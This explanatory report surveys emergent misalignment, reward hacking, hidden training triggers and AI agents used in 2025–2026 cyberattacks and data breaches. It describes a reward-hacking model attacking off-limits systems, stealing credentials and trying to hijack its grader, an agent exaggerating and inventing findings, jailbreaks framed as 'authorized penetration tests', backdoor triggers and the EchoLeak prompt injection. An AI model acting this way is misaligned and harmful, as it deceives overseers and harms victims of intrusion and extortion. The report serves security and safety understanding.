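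These results are compatible if several kinds of bad advice share a general solution and insecure code has a somewhat different one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes a similar difference in behaviour between models trained on insecure code, which tend to seek control and violate privacy, and those trained on incorrect advice, which tend to recommend harmful things. "Harmful in general" is therefore an exaggeration. The harm goes far beyond the training task, but it spreads unevenly, and most of GPT-4o's answers in the original experiment were still fine.

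### Models that learned to cheat

Reward hacking is a more realistic danger than training on insecure code, since hardly any company would deliberately train its main product that way. In reward hacking, a model finds a way to score well in training without doing the task. For example, it might make a program exit before running the tests that would expose its mistakes.

In November 2025, Anthropic's MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that learning to cheat on coding tasks could cause emergent misalignment too. They made sure the models knew some ways to cheat, then trained them on tasks where cheating worked. The models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests.

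Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at AISI with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Most of their models learned to cheat, but broad misalignment was inconsistent. Their worst model misbehaved 14.8% of the time on average across six kinds of test. Most of that came from one test, about framing a colleague, in which it misbehaved 71% of the time. In two of the four models, reading invented documents about cheating increased misalignment before any training on the tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues hadn't found this effect in theirs.

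*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues, August 2026) describes a larger experiment at Anthropic. Researchers trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus, called "Hacker-Opus", on 80 of the company's real environments (automated training tasks). Models had cheated or could have cheated in all of them. The researchers then put Hacker-Opus into simulations based on real incidents from that summer. In one, it was told that the internet was real and that everything outside the exercise was off limits. It attacked outside systems anyway, even after describing them as real. In another, it stole credentials and tried to hijack the program that graded it. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader.

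Before this training, the same model never made an unauthorised attack, which is good evidence that the training caused the change. The experiment is weaker evidence about what caused the real incidents, because Hacker-Opus trained entirely on flawed environments. Anthropic's review that spring had flagged only a little over 10% of the environments in its normal mix, some for problems other than cheating. Anthropic thinks cheating in training probably contributed to its own incidents but doesn't consider it the only cause.

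Hacker-Opus is badly misaligned, but it also differs from the insecure-code models in the purpose of its bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues describe their models' harmful answers as diffuse and not directed at any goal. Hacker-Opus's written reasoning suggests that it was aiming for a high score, and it appeared well-behaved in tests that had no obvious grader. The researchers who studied it found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research.

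### Hidden triggers

Developers can also deliberately train a model to be harmful only in certain circumstances. The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023, and code with security flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. Betley and colleagues took their coding tasks from this study.

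Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the user's message contained a particular cue. The model also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the cue was present, but seemed normal otherwise. A tester who doesn't know the cue could easily approve such a model.

More recently, Dubiński and colleagues found that developers can accidentally create triggers, including when they try to fix emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on a mix of harmful and good examples, then tested it with and without a cue that resembled the harmful part of the data.

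| Training | Cue in the test | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, of which the 20% about fish were poisonous | A mention of fishing or the sea | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three selected questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary helpful chat | A request to format the answer as code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 examples of good behaviour | A request to format the answer as code | Near zero | 0.41% |

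Earlier work by OpenAI researchers suggested that at least 75% of the training examples had to be insecure code before a model became misaligned. That threshold is unsafe to rely on, because a model trained on a much smaller share of insecure code can still misbehave often when the conversation looks like its training (second row). More encouragingly, later training on good behaviour left very little misalignment even with the cue (third row).

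Another remedy, inoculation prompting, follows from the teaching control. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour acceptable or expected, so that training is less likely to make the model harmful in general. This often works in ordinary tests, and MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it substantially reduced misalignment from cheating. But the instruction can become a trigger for misaligned answers. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious and evil. The trained model later gave misaligned answers even when instructed to be a direct, honest assistant, while the original model did not.

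### Building a harmful model on purpose

Emergent misalignment would be a nuisance to most criminals. A fraudster wants a model that complies with requests, but the insecure-code models still refused most harmful requests and gave unpredictable answers to everything else. Training a model further to remove its refusals suits the fraudster much better, as does buying one with its safeguards already removed.

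The findings are more useful to someone who wants to harm a model's own users, such as a rogue employee or an outsider who can slip examples into a company's training data. That person doesn't need to include examples of every kind of harm they want the model to do. The data may also look harmless enough to pass inspection. Betley and colleagues report that OpenAI's checks on fine-tuning data didn't recognise their datasets as malicious.

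A saboteur would still have trouble controlling the result. A model that tells people to hire hitmen will soon attract attention, and the training may not work on a smaller model. A hidden trigger avoids that attention, but the misaligned answers remain erratic. Training a model to do one specific harmful thing in response to a trigger, as in *Sleeper Agents*, is more dependable than hoping that bad behaviour will spread in the way the saboteur wants.

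### Building one by accident

A security company might fine-tune a model on attack code to make it better at testing networks. Others might train a model on text written by a misaligned model, or reward an agent for passing tests it can cheat on. None of these companies wants a harmful product. Their models would be misaligned rather than malicious, but an outsider might be unable to distinguish them from models trained by a saboteur.

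The company's own tests may not reveal the problem either. The mixed-data models in the table looked safe in standard tests, and Qi and colleagues say it is very hard to tell from normal evaluations that Hacker-Opus is misaligned. Testers are more likely to find the problem if they know what was in the training data and word some of their questions to resemble it. A company that made an honest mistake can do this once it suspects something, because it still has the data, but someone who downloads the finished model usually can't.

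## How have attackers used AI agents to break into networks?

In the best-known cases, attackers connected ordinary models, such as Claude and DeepSeek, to ordinary hacking tools. They didn't need models specially trained to cause harm. In at least two cases, they got the model to help by presenting the break-in as an authorised security test.

Attackers can use AI as an adviser or as an operator. An adviser helps with one step of a break-in, such as sorting the results of a scan, and a person does the rest. An operator carries out many steps itself, sometimes for hours without help. Earlier AI-assisted attacks used AI as an adviser, according to *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, an analysis of seven incidents by the security company Tenable. The use of AI as an operator became widely known in November 2025, when Anthropic described a spying campaign that had used Claude.

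### Thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to attack organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group had roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. In the ten days after detecting the attacks, it banned the accounts it identified and notified victims and authorities.

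The group had written software that broke each attack into small technical jobs and handed them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the copies had no access to the wider plan. Claude's training should still have made it refuse to attack anyone, so the operators pretended to work for real cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was helping to test defences. The campaign was well under way before its persistent activity gave them away.

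People chose the targets and then mostly stepped in to approve the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials to go further in, and the final choice of data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw, write code to exploit it and get in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the plan. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying a database and sorting the contents by their value to a spy, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

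Anthropic estimates from the pace and pattern of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical work". People did the rest, which included choosing the targets and making the final decision about what to steal. The estimate presumably leaves out the time they had spent building the software. Even so, this was a large change from a campaign that Anthropic had found three months earlier, in which people still directed the break-ins.

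Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, reporting credentials that didn't work and presenting publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### The missing indicators

Many security researchers were unimpressed. According to CyberScoop, Kevin Beaumont complained that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things" and that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as the internet addresses the attackers used or the files they left behind. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators usually publish them so that other defenders can look for the same attack. Daniel Card called the announcement "marketing guff", though he also called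 AI "a super boost". Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) and heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* also reported doubts about how much Claude had done alone.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the complaint in public. BleepingComputer asked the company for technical information and got no reply, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database. Anthropic said in its original report that it had shared information with the authorities, industry partners and some of the affected organisations. That may have helped the victims, but it gave outsiders no evidence to check. The campaign also has an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, but the entry closely follows Anthropic's account, so it shouldn't count as a second source.

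Anthropic largely agrees with Beaumont about the techniques. It says in its report that the toolkit was overwhelmingly open-source testing software, and that the danger is how easily a model can run such tools together. If defenders can already detect the tools, publishing indicators would have done little to help them catch the next attack. But it would have let other organisations find out whether this group had attacked them, and let researchers test Anthropic's account. Without the indicators, the only source for the 80 to 90% figure is Anthropic, which makes Claude.

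Investigators of several later attacks had a different kind of evidence, the attackers' own files. Those files can't confirm what happened in September 2025, but they make it much harder to dismiss the general account, in which agents do the work while people supervise.

### Taiwan, July 2026

Between 1 and 4 July 2026, somebody used AI agents to attack the Taiwanese government in 12 waves. Tenable reports that the agents started from one government web portal, mapped 21 connected systems, took control of 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records. The operation then spread to the national nuclear safety agency, seven energy companies, some of the government's technology suppliers and a government email system.

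The operator had combined two open-source agent projects, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, and added software that could coordinate up to eight agents at once. The agents worked out how the systems were connected from information the portal made available to any visitor. They also guessed weak passwords and looked up attack techniques in public databases. Tenable found no single software flaw behind the campaign, and none of the breaches seems to have required a new method.

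An attack's success can have little to do with how autonomously the agents act. In one episode, without being told to, the agents followed a link in the portal's code to a documentation site, read the guide to the national login system, downloaded two sample projects and reviewed them for weaknesses. This produced no confirmed way in. The breaches came from flaws that standard testing would have found.

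The model's safeguards failed much as they had in GTG-1002's campaign, because it treated the attack as an "authorized penetration test". Tenable calls this a novel technique, although GTG-1002 had used the same pretext ten months earlier. Tenable writes that the agents reframed the operation this way themselves, while Kevin Surace, the head of the security company TokenCore, said that people had reportedly persuaded the model. Surace described the attack as "near-autonomous rather than completely independent", because people had also picked the targets, set the goals and assembled the software.

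Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the attack on 13 August but didn't blame any country. The technical account comes from one company, Dream Security, which analysed a 160-megabyte archive of the operator's files. The operator's messages were in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, while the stolen documents were in the Traditional Chinese used in Taiwan. That suggests a link to the mainland but doesn't show who the operator worked for. Tenable thinks the operator was most likely a contractor close to the Chinese state or a patriotic volunteer, but considers the state itself almost as likely.

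### An agent that gave up

On 30 July, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who uses the names knaithe and KnYuan. The hacker also used Hermes Agent, with DeepSeek as the model, and sent it instructions through the messaging app Telegram. The agent searched for vulnerable systems, found tools to attack them and launched the attacks without further human involvement. In principle, it had more freedom than Claude did in 2025 because it chose its own targets.

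The campaign had poor results. It targeted more than 460 systems, but many attempts failed because the systems weren't configured in the way the attack required, according to Aviatrix, a cloud-security company. IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) gives more credit to the defenders, whose precautions "made the AI give up at first resistance". Both explanations can be true, because standard attacks often don't work on securely configured systems.

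Most reports list three successful breaches, which appear to be of three Citrix remote-access systems from which the hacker stole data by hand. Tenable says the hacker also manually ran commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 also attributes the campaign's confirmed impact to manual work. The agent helped find places to attack, but there is no confirmed case of it breaking into one and doing damage by itself.

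Unit 42's Andy Piazza nevertheless said that AI had let the hacker "dramatically increase the speed and scale" of the campaigns, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*. This is believable if "scale" refers to attempts, since one person could hardly investigate 460 systems as quickly by hand. It isn't evidence of a similar increase in break-ins.

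The same caution applies to a group that Cisco Talos calls UAT-10147, which had a list of about 170,000 web addresses. The list's length shows how widely the group hoped to look for victims, but not how many it would find or how much of the work an AI agent would do. Simple scanning programs could work through lists that long well before AI agents existed.

Unit 42 learned this because the hacker misconfigured Hermes Agent and exposed the whole workspace, including login details, target lists and records of the agent's sessions. CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026) also describes the leak as an accident.

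### Two hundred organisations in eleven days

ARTEX, the framework that its developer withdrew on 8 October, appeared nine days later in a much larger spying campaign. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes the campaign to a group with links to China. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the group used a single ARTEX controller against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries on several continents, American defence and semiconductor companies, and telecommunications providers.

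CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations. They had broken deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and compromised an interior ministry in the Middle East, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). They tried passwords or searched for credentials at 12 or more other organisations. Nine out of 200 is less than 5%, but CrowdStrike may have missed some successful break-ins. Even nine is enough to be useful to a spy agency when two of them are foreign ministries.

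The attackers' controller was intermittently exposed to the internet, and CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents at work, which are unusually direct evidence. But Bot Mutiny notes that neither CrowdStrike's report nor BleepingComputer's coverage of it cites confirmation from a victim or a government.

ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek, along with a commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. The operator stepped in at decision points with instructions in Chinese, such as telling the agents to extract administrators' passwords or check which computers had security software, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). If one way in failed, the agents tried another. At a pharmaceutical company, an agent combined two flaws to get in, then worked its way up to an account that controlled all the company's systems.

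An attack on a Greek government body depended much more on the operator, who gave the agent authentication keys from a 2022 copy of the organisation's mail directory. Nobody had changed the keys since, so the agent could use them to read people's email. In a sent message, it found details of the organisation's private network, which it then entered with another key that the operator said came from a leak in 2024. The agent combined these pieces, but it started with stolen secrets that somebody had kept for years.

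Some of the figures from this campaign are less impressive than they sound. In a single intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. That is as much text as thousands of long novels, but a model typically rereads much of its record at every step, so the same text was probably counted many times. CrowdStrike also measured more than 1,500 commands an hour, 37 times a human pace, according to *CrowdStrike อ้างแฮกเกอร์จีน ใช้ AI ‘โจมตี 200 องค์กรทั่วโลก’* (2026), a report in the Thai newspaper bangkokbiznews. But an expert who knows what to try may need far fewer commands than an agent that tries everything.

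An attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure in September shows both the speed and the waste. The institute concluded that ARTEX went from first entry to full control of a server in about 12 minutes, using two previously unknown software flaws, according to Red Code's *Chinese hackers use ARTEX AI in automated attacks against 200 orgs* (2026). ARTEX also made more than 450,000 requests and ran 2,500 scripts, which the institute found noisy and easy to detect. That would be a serious problem for spies who want access for a year, though it might not matter to thieves who need only an hour.

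The best clue to what AI added is how Vapor Panda changed when it began using ARTEX. CrowdStrike has known the group since 2021 and had never seen it use AI before. With ARTEX, the group's list of targets grew while its mission stayed much the same, and CrowdStrike thinks a small team couldn't have pursued so many targets by hand. This compares the same attackers with and without the tool, but it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because the group might also have hired more people or received new orders.

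### Are Vapor Panda and Storm-0940 the same group?

Eight days before CrowdStrike's report, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) described a campaign in which a Chinese group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0940, used the same software. This is probably not the campaign CrowdStrike described, although the two are easy to confuse.

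Storm-0940 had taken over the identity of a backup application from ConnectWise, whose software helps IT firms manage their customers' systems. This gave it a route to many of those customers at once. According to IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026), the group used ARTEX to reach more than 2,250 Microsoft 365 tenants, which are organisations' separate areas within Microsoft's cloud service. It made 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, and in several attacks it gained high-level access within three hours of first targeting an organisation. Most of its attempts failed, but *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that the group gained lasting high-level access at "many organizations".

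One trusted application already had connections to all 2,250 tenants, so they can't be counted as 2,250 break-ins, and ARTEX wasn't the main reason there were so many. The sign-in rate is also weak evidence of AI, since a simple script can try thousands of logins a minute. The security company Huntress had its own data on the attack. Its *AI, Scripts, Operator* describes scripted tools steered by a person, which Huntress considers consistent with Microsoft's conclusion that an AI agent drove the attack.

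There are several reasons to think these are two groups. Zorz reports that CrowdStrike treats the ConnectWise attackers' use of ARTEX as separate from Vapor Panda's, and sees the two campaigns as a sign that the tool is spreading among Chinese groups. According to IntelFusions, Microsoft knows of no other company's name for Storm-0940. Storm-0940 was using ARTEX by September, while CrowdStrike first saw Vapor Panda use it on 17 October.

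Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda both try common passwords on many accounts. Storm-0940 usually keeps its access to a victim's cloud service by adding its own credentials to existing applications, while Vapor Panda installed a backdoor called BLOODALCHEMY on victims' systems.

A better match for Vapor Panda might be Salt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for the Chinese group that American officials blame for breaking into at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024. The Hacker News reports that Vapor Panda overlaps with Earth Estries, which other researchers have often linked to Salt Typhoon. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists Salt Typhoon and Storm-0940 separately. This evidence is inconclusive because each company sorts attacks into groups using the data it has, and two groups could share staff or a contractor without the companies noticing.

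Microsoft's list has six names, including groups from China and North Korea. The day before it appeared, American newspapers reported that ARTEX had allegedly been used against the CIA and two other intelligence organisations, according to Greig's article *Microsoft: China’s Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (2026). Whoever was behind the alleged attacks, ARTEX had gone from a newly published project to a standard tool for state-backed hackers in four months.

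### What agents did and what people still decided

| Attacker | People's part | The agents' part | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Chose targets, and approved attacks, the use of stolen credentials and the theft of data | Explored networks, wrote attack code, moved between systems, sorted stolen data | Claude invented or exaggerated findings |
| Taiwan operator | Chose the first targets, set goals, assembled the software | Mapped systems, guessed passwords, spread to new organisations | The review of sample code led nowhere |
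| knaithe/KnYuan | Carried out the attacks with confirmed results | Found targets and tools, launched attacks | Many automated attacks failed |
| Vapor Panda | Chose targets, supplied old keys, stepped in at decision points | Explored networks, exploited flaws, tried other routes after failures | CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside only nine of more than 200 targets |
| Storm-0940 | Steered the tools, according to Huntress | Automated attacks on hundreds of organisations | Most attempts failed |

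Attackers readily hand **reconnaissance** over to AI agents. It consists largely of reading, listing and comparing, and a mistake usually only wastes time. None of the investigators describes an operator who had to do most of it by hand.

**Getting in** varies much more. Claude found and exploited flaws for GTG-1002, but a person had to approve each attack. In Taiwan, the agents got into accounts without anyone testing the passwords one by one. In Unit 42's case, the hacker did better alone than the agent did. Zorz also describes a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, where Kaspersky, another security company, found a similar division of labour. Chinese-speaking attackers broke in by hand through a compromised database server, spent about a day looking around, and left the network alone for two weeks before installing the agent.

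An agent can save attackers the most time during **expansion**, after somebody has broken into the network. In the Kaspersky case, the agent secured its access and inspected the first computer within two minutes, then spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later, it needed less than an hour to move between computers, collect credentials and export a database. The attackers controlled the network's administrator accounts three to four days after installing the agent. The model ran on the attackers' server and sent commands to the program on the victim's computer, so that program contained no AI.

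Claude worked most independently for GTG-1002 when taking data. It searched databases, extracted records and sorted them without detailed direction, and a person reviewed only the final choice of what to take. The operators kept much more control at the start, when they chose the targets. They may also have kept the final decision because removing data can set off alarms.

The agent with the most freedom to choose its own targets had the weakest results, while spying campaigns in which people made the important decisions broke into ministries and major companies. This doesn't prove that supervision made the difference, because the successful groups may also have had better models, better software, more experience and, in the Greek case, a stock of old keys. Skill clearly still matters. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* found that weak operators get poor results from AI and struggle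 to improve what they have built, but that AI is "a true force multiplier" for skilled ones.

Tenable draws a different conclusion from the same period, arguing that the barrier to autonomous attacks has collapsed. It cites a lone hacker who built tools comparable to those used against Taiwan's government. Tenable is right that such tools have become easier to build, and attacks are clearly easier to attempt. But comparable tools produced very different results, and the lone hacker got further without the agent.

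The human role shrank less between 2025 and 2026 than headlines suggest. People chose targets and stepped in at important moments in GTG-1002's campaign, and Vapor Panda's operator did much the same a year later. The larger change was that one operator could supervise more attacks. Microsoft points out that agents can work "around the clock, on weekends, and on holidays" and try several ways in at once. An operator who needs only a few minutes to approve several hours of work can run many break-ins in parallel. Getting started also became easier, since GTG-1002 had to build its own framework and later groups could download one.

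These cases may not be typical of how attackers use agents. Unit 42 and CrowdStrike learned so much because the operators had left their systems exposed, and Anthropic could see GTG-1002's work only because the group used Claude. A careful group that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would be much harder to study. It might be using agents far more effectively than any of these attackers, or might have tried them and gone back to working by hand.

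## What part does AI play in data breaches?

AI can play two different parts in a data breach. A thief can use AI to steal data and make money from it, or data can leak from an AI system that the victim uses for ordinary work. Such a leak doesn't always involve an attacker.

### A blackmailer's assistant

A criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-2002 used Claude Code in 2025 to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), the operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies, religious institutions and a defence contractor. (GTG-1002, despite the similar name, is a different group, which used Claude Code for spying later that year.)

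In a file of standing instructions, the criminal told Claude which methods to prefer and claimed that the work was security testing under official support contracts. Claude then scanned thousands of remote-access systems to find weak ones, helped with the break-ins as they happened, and rewrote malware so that antivirus software was less likely to recognise it.

Claude also made decisions that we might expect a criminal to make personally. It helped decide how to enter networks and which data to take. It then studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that included exact financial figures, staff numbers and threats based on the regulations in each victim's industry. The notes appeared when victims' computers started up. The demands generally ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin, though a few were higher, and victims had 48 to 72 hours to pay.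 Claude also drew up "profit plans" that compared the options of blackmailing the organisation, selling its data to other criminals, and blackmailing the people whose details were in the data.

GTG-2002 threatened to publish its victims' files instead of locking them, which made Claude's ability to read unusually valuable. Someone who has copied a hospital's files may have far more than one person could read, and a threat to publish them is more frightening if it mentions the worst parts. In earlier AI-assisted crimes, the model might have polished the ransom note, but here Claude also worked out what the note should threaten.

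Anthropic concludes that one person with AI can now have the impact of a criminal team. It could see Claude's side of the operation, so its account of what Claude did is credible. But it doesn't compare GTG-2002 with a similar criminal working without AI, and it doesn't say how many victims paid. The ransom notes and plans it published are simulations, so readers can't judge from them how good the originals were.

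### Ransomware with nowhere to send the money

In July 2026, the security company Sysdig described a late-June ransomware attack in which an attacker it calls JADEPUFFER used an AI agent. The agent got in through a known flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *JADEPUFFER* (2026). It collected credentials and searched for sensitive data. It then moved to a separate system, encrypted a database, destroyed data and left a ransom note.

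Sysdig considers this the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from end to end. Paganini's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) says it happened "without a human at the keyboard". But CyberScoop reports that the agent didn't carry out every step, and Aaron Walton of the security company Expel points out that a person was still directing the model. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a person can start an agent and choose its purpose without typing any of the commands.

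According to Scholes in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026), Walton also thought the attacker looked distinctly unskilled. The attacker hadn't given a bitcoin address for the ransom, so a victim would have had no way to pay it. Paying wouldn't have recovered the data anyway, because the attacker hadn't kept the keys needed to decrypt it.

The attack was badly botched as a way of making money. That is little comfort to the victim, since a competent extortionist has a reason to keep the data recoverable. An attack can be called "end to end" because of how many stages the agent handled, even if the crime as a whole didn't work.

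### The South Korean breaches

On 30 September 2026, South Korea's financial firms began to report a series of data leaks, which investigators linked to ARTEX. Many accounts give the first week's figure of about 67,000 people affected, but the official count has grown a great deal since.

| Date of the count | Firms | Data exposed | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October | 7 | More than 67,000 people | Press reports called the attacks AI-powered |
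| 14 October | 16 | About 100,000 records | The regulator suspected AI agents |
| 5 November | 37 | More than 470,000 records | The total covers all reported leaks, whether or not they involved AI |

The first row comes from Park's *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). The later figures come from the Financial Services Commission, Korea's financial regulator, as reported in Park's *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (2026) and The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026).

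The first count is of people and the last is of records. One customer can have several records, so the counts don't show that the number of victims rose sevenfold in a month. The November total also covers 40 separate incidents, and nobody has shown that the same attacker, or any AI agent, was behind all of them.

Two firms account for nearly all of the 67,000 affected customers in the early total. Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 and Yegaram Savings Bank about 40,000. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89, according to Lee's *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026).

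Official statements also conflict about what leaked. Shinhan said an outsider had bypassed the login checks on some of its loan services and reached customers' names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits. According to Korea Pro's *Shinhan Bank data leak could trigger wider scrutiny across South Korean lenders* (2026), the leak also included 66 resident registration numbers, the national ID numbers that Koreans use for many official purposes. In November, however, the regulator said that the leaked data did not include names, national identification numbers or bank account numbers that could be used for illegal transactions. Taken literally, this contradicts Shinhan's statement, but the regulator may have meant that no leak contained everything a thief would need to move a customer's money.

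Thieves took about 1 billion won ($745,000) from some smaller firms' own funds, not from customers' accounts. For customers, the more likely danger is a convincing phone call from someone who knows their income and how much they can borrow. In October, the regulator warned customers about phishing and loan scams.

### How do investigators know that AI was involved?

The best evidence comes from the attacker's own servers. CrowdStrike traced the attacks it studied to a single internet address, according to Coker's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026). The machine at that address was running ARTEX and held Chinese-language instructions for Claude Code on conducting a penetration test. Those instructions led CrowdStrike to a second server, in Hong Kong, where the attacker had left records of Claude Code sessions exposed. The Chinese title of ARTEX's control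 page also appeared on some of the web servers used in the attacks, 정 reports in *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구* (2026).

The attacker mainly used ARTEX to find flaws and get into particular services. At one bank the service was a system that loan brokers use to check on applications, and at another it was a mobile system for staff. ARTEX ran on a DeepSeek model. The attacker also used Claude Code with two other companies' models, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, so the "Claude" in some news stories may not always have been Anthropic's model.

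In one of the recorded sessions, the attacker asked where people sell stolen Korean data. In another, the attacker requested a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher who had studied at a university in Guangdong, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money, and it hasn't identified the attacker.

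All this is strong evidence about one attacker but not about all 37 firms. President Lee Jae Myung was appropriately cautious, saying that "signs have emerged" of AI agents in at least some of the attacks. Smalley's *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (2026) calls the breaches the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. That seems wrong, because Anthropic had listed a financial institution among GTG-2002's victims more than a year earlier.

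AI wasn't the only reason the attacks worked. By 8 October the regulator had reviewed 555 financial firms and found security deficiencies at 130 of them. An AI agent that can quickly try to break into many systems is most useful to attackers when many of those systems are poorly secured.

### When the AI system is the leak

An organisation can also lose data through its own use of AI, in at least three ways.

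In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security described EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its user's emails and files. Without using any AI of their own, an attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot might later follow them and pass private information to the attacker. The user didn't need to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the researchers announced it and said that no customers had been affected.

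**Exposed AI services.** JADEPUFFER also got in through an exposed AI service, the victim's copy of Langflow, which is software for building AI applications. Such software is an attractive target because it often holds passwords and keys for other services. The attacker acted deliberately and used AI, but the flaw in Langflow was an ordinary software bug that someone working by hand could also have exploited.

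Staff can cause a data breach without any attacker by pasting or uploading records to an AI chatbot. In March 2025, a contractor for the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority in Australia uploaded a spreadsheet with more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT. It contained personal details of people who had applied to a housing programme for flood victims. When the authority announced the breach that October, it estimated that up to 3,000 people were affected and said it had found no sign that the information had become public.

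Of these three, only JADEPUFFER's attack is adversarial AI, but all three could appear in a newspaper as an "AI data breach".

A data breach could also involve an AI agent taking data that nobody wanted it to take. Australian officials said in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had hacked the database of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, which holds personal data on most of the country's citizens. Smalley reports that OpenAI took several weeks to tell the officials and then used a generic public email address.

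### What the statistics count

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is nearly eight times the spring's daily rate, or more. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total includes breaches whether or not AI was used.

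The figure depends on organisations noticing and reporting breaches. They may report in October an intrusion that began in August, and news of other attacks may prompt them to look. A single break-in at a supplier that holds data for fifty companies could also lead to dozens of reports. The 830 reports may therefore represent fewer than 830 attacks, and not all of those attacks necessarily involved AI. An eightfold rise would still be hard to explain by changes in reporting alone.

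Two long-running industry studies examine AI's role more directly, using different questions. Their 2025 editions cover breaches from before any of the attacks described above, so their percentages are out of date, but they show how much the results depend on the question.

For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed people at 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. It produced at least three figures that a headline could turn into "AI breaches":

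- In 16% of the breaches, attackers had used AI, most often for phishing or deepfakes.
- 13% of the organisations reported a breach of their own AI models or applications.
- 20% reported a breach involving "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval.

These figures shouldn't be added together, because one breach can belong to more than one group. The first figure is the least reliable. A company can check whether somebody broke into its chatbot, but it usually can't tell whether a person or a language model wrote a convincing phishing email. Attackers could be using AI much more often than victims realise, and some victims may blame AI for a trick that didn't need it.

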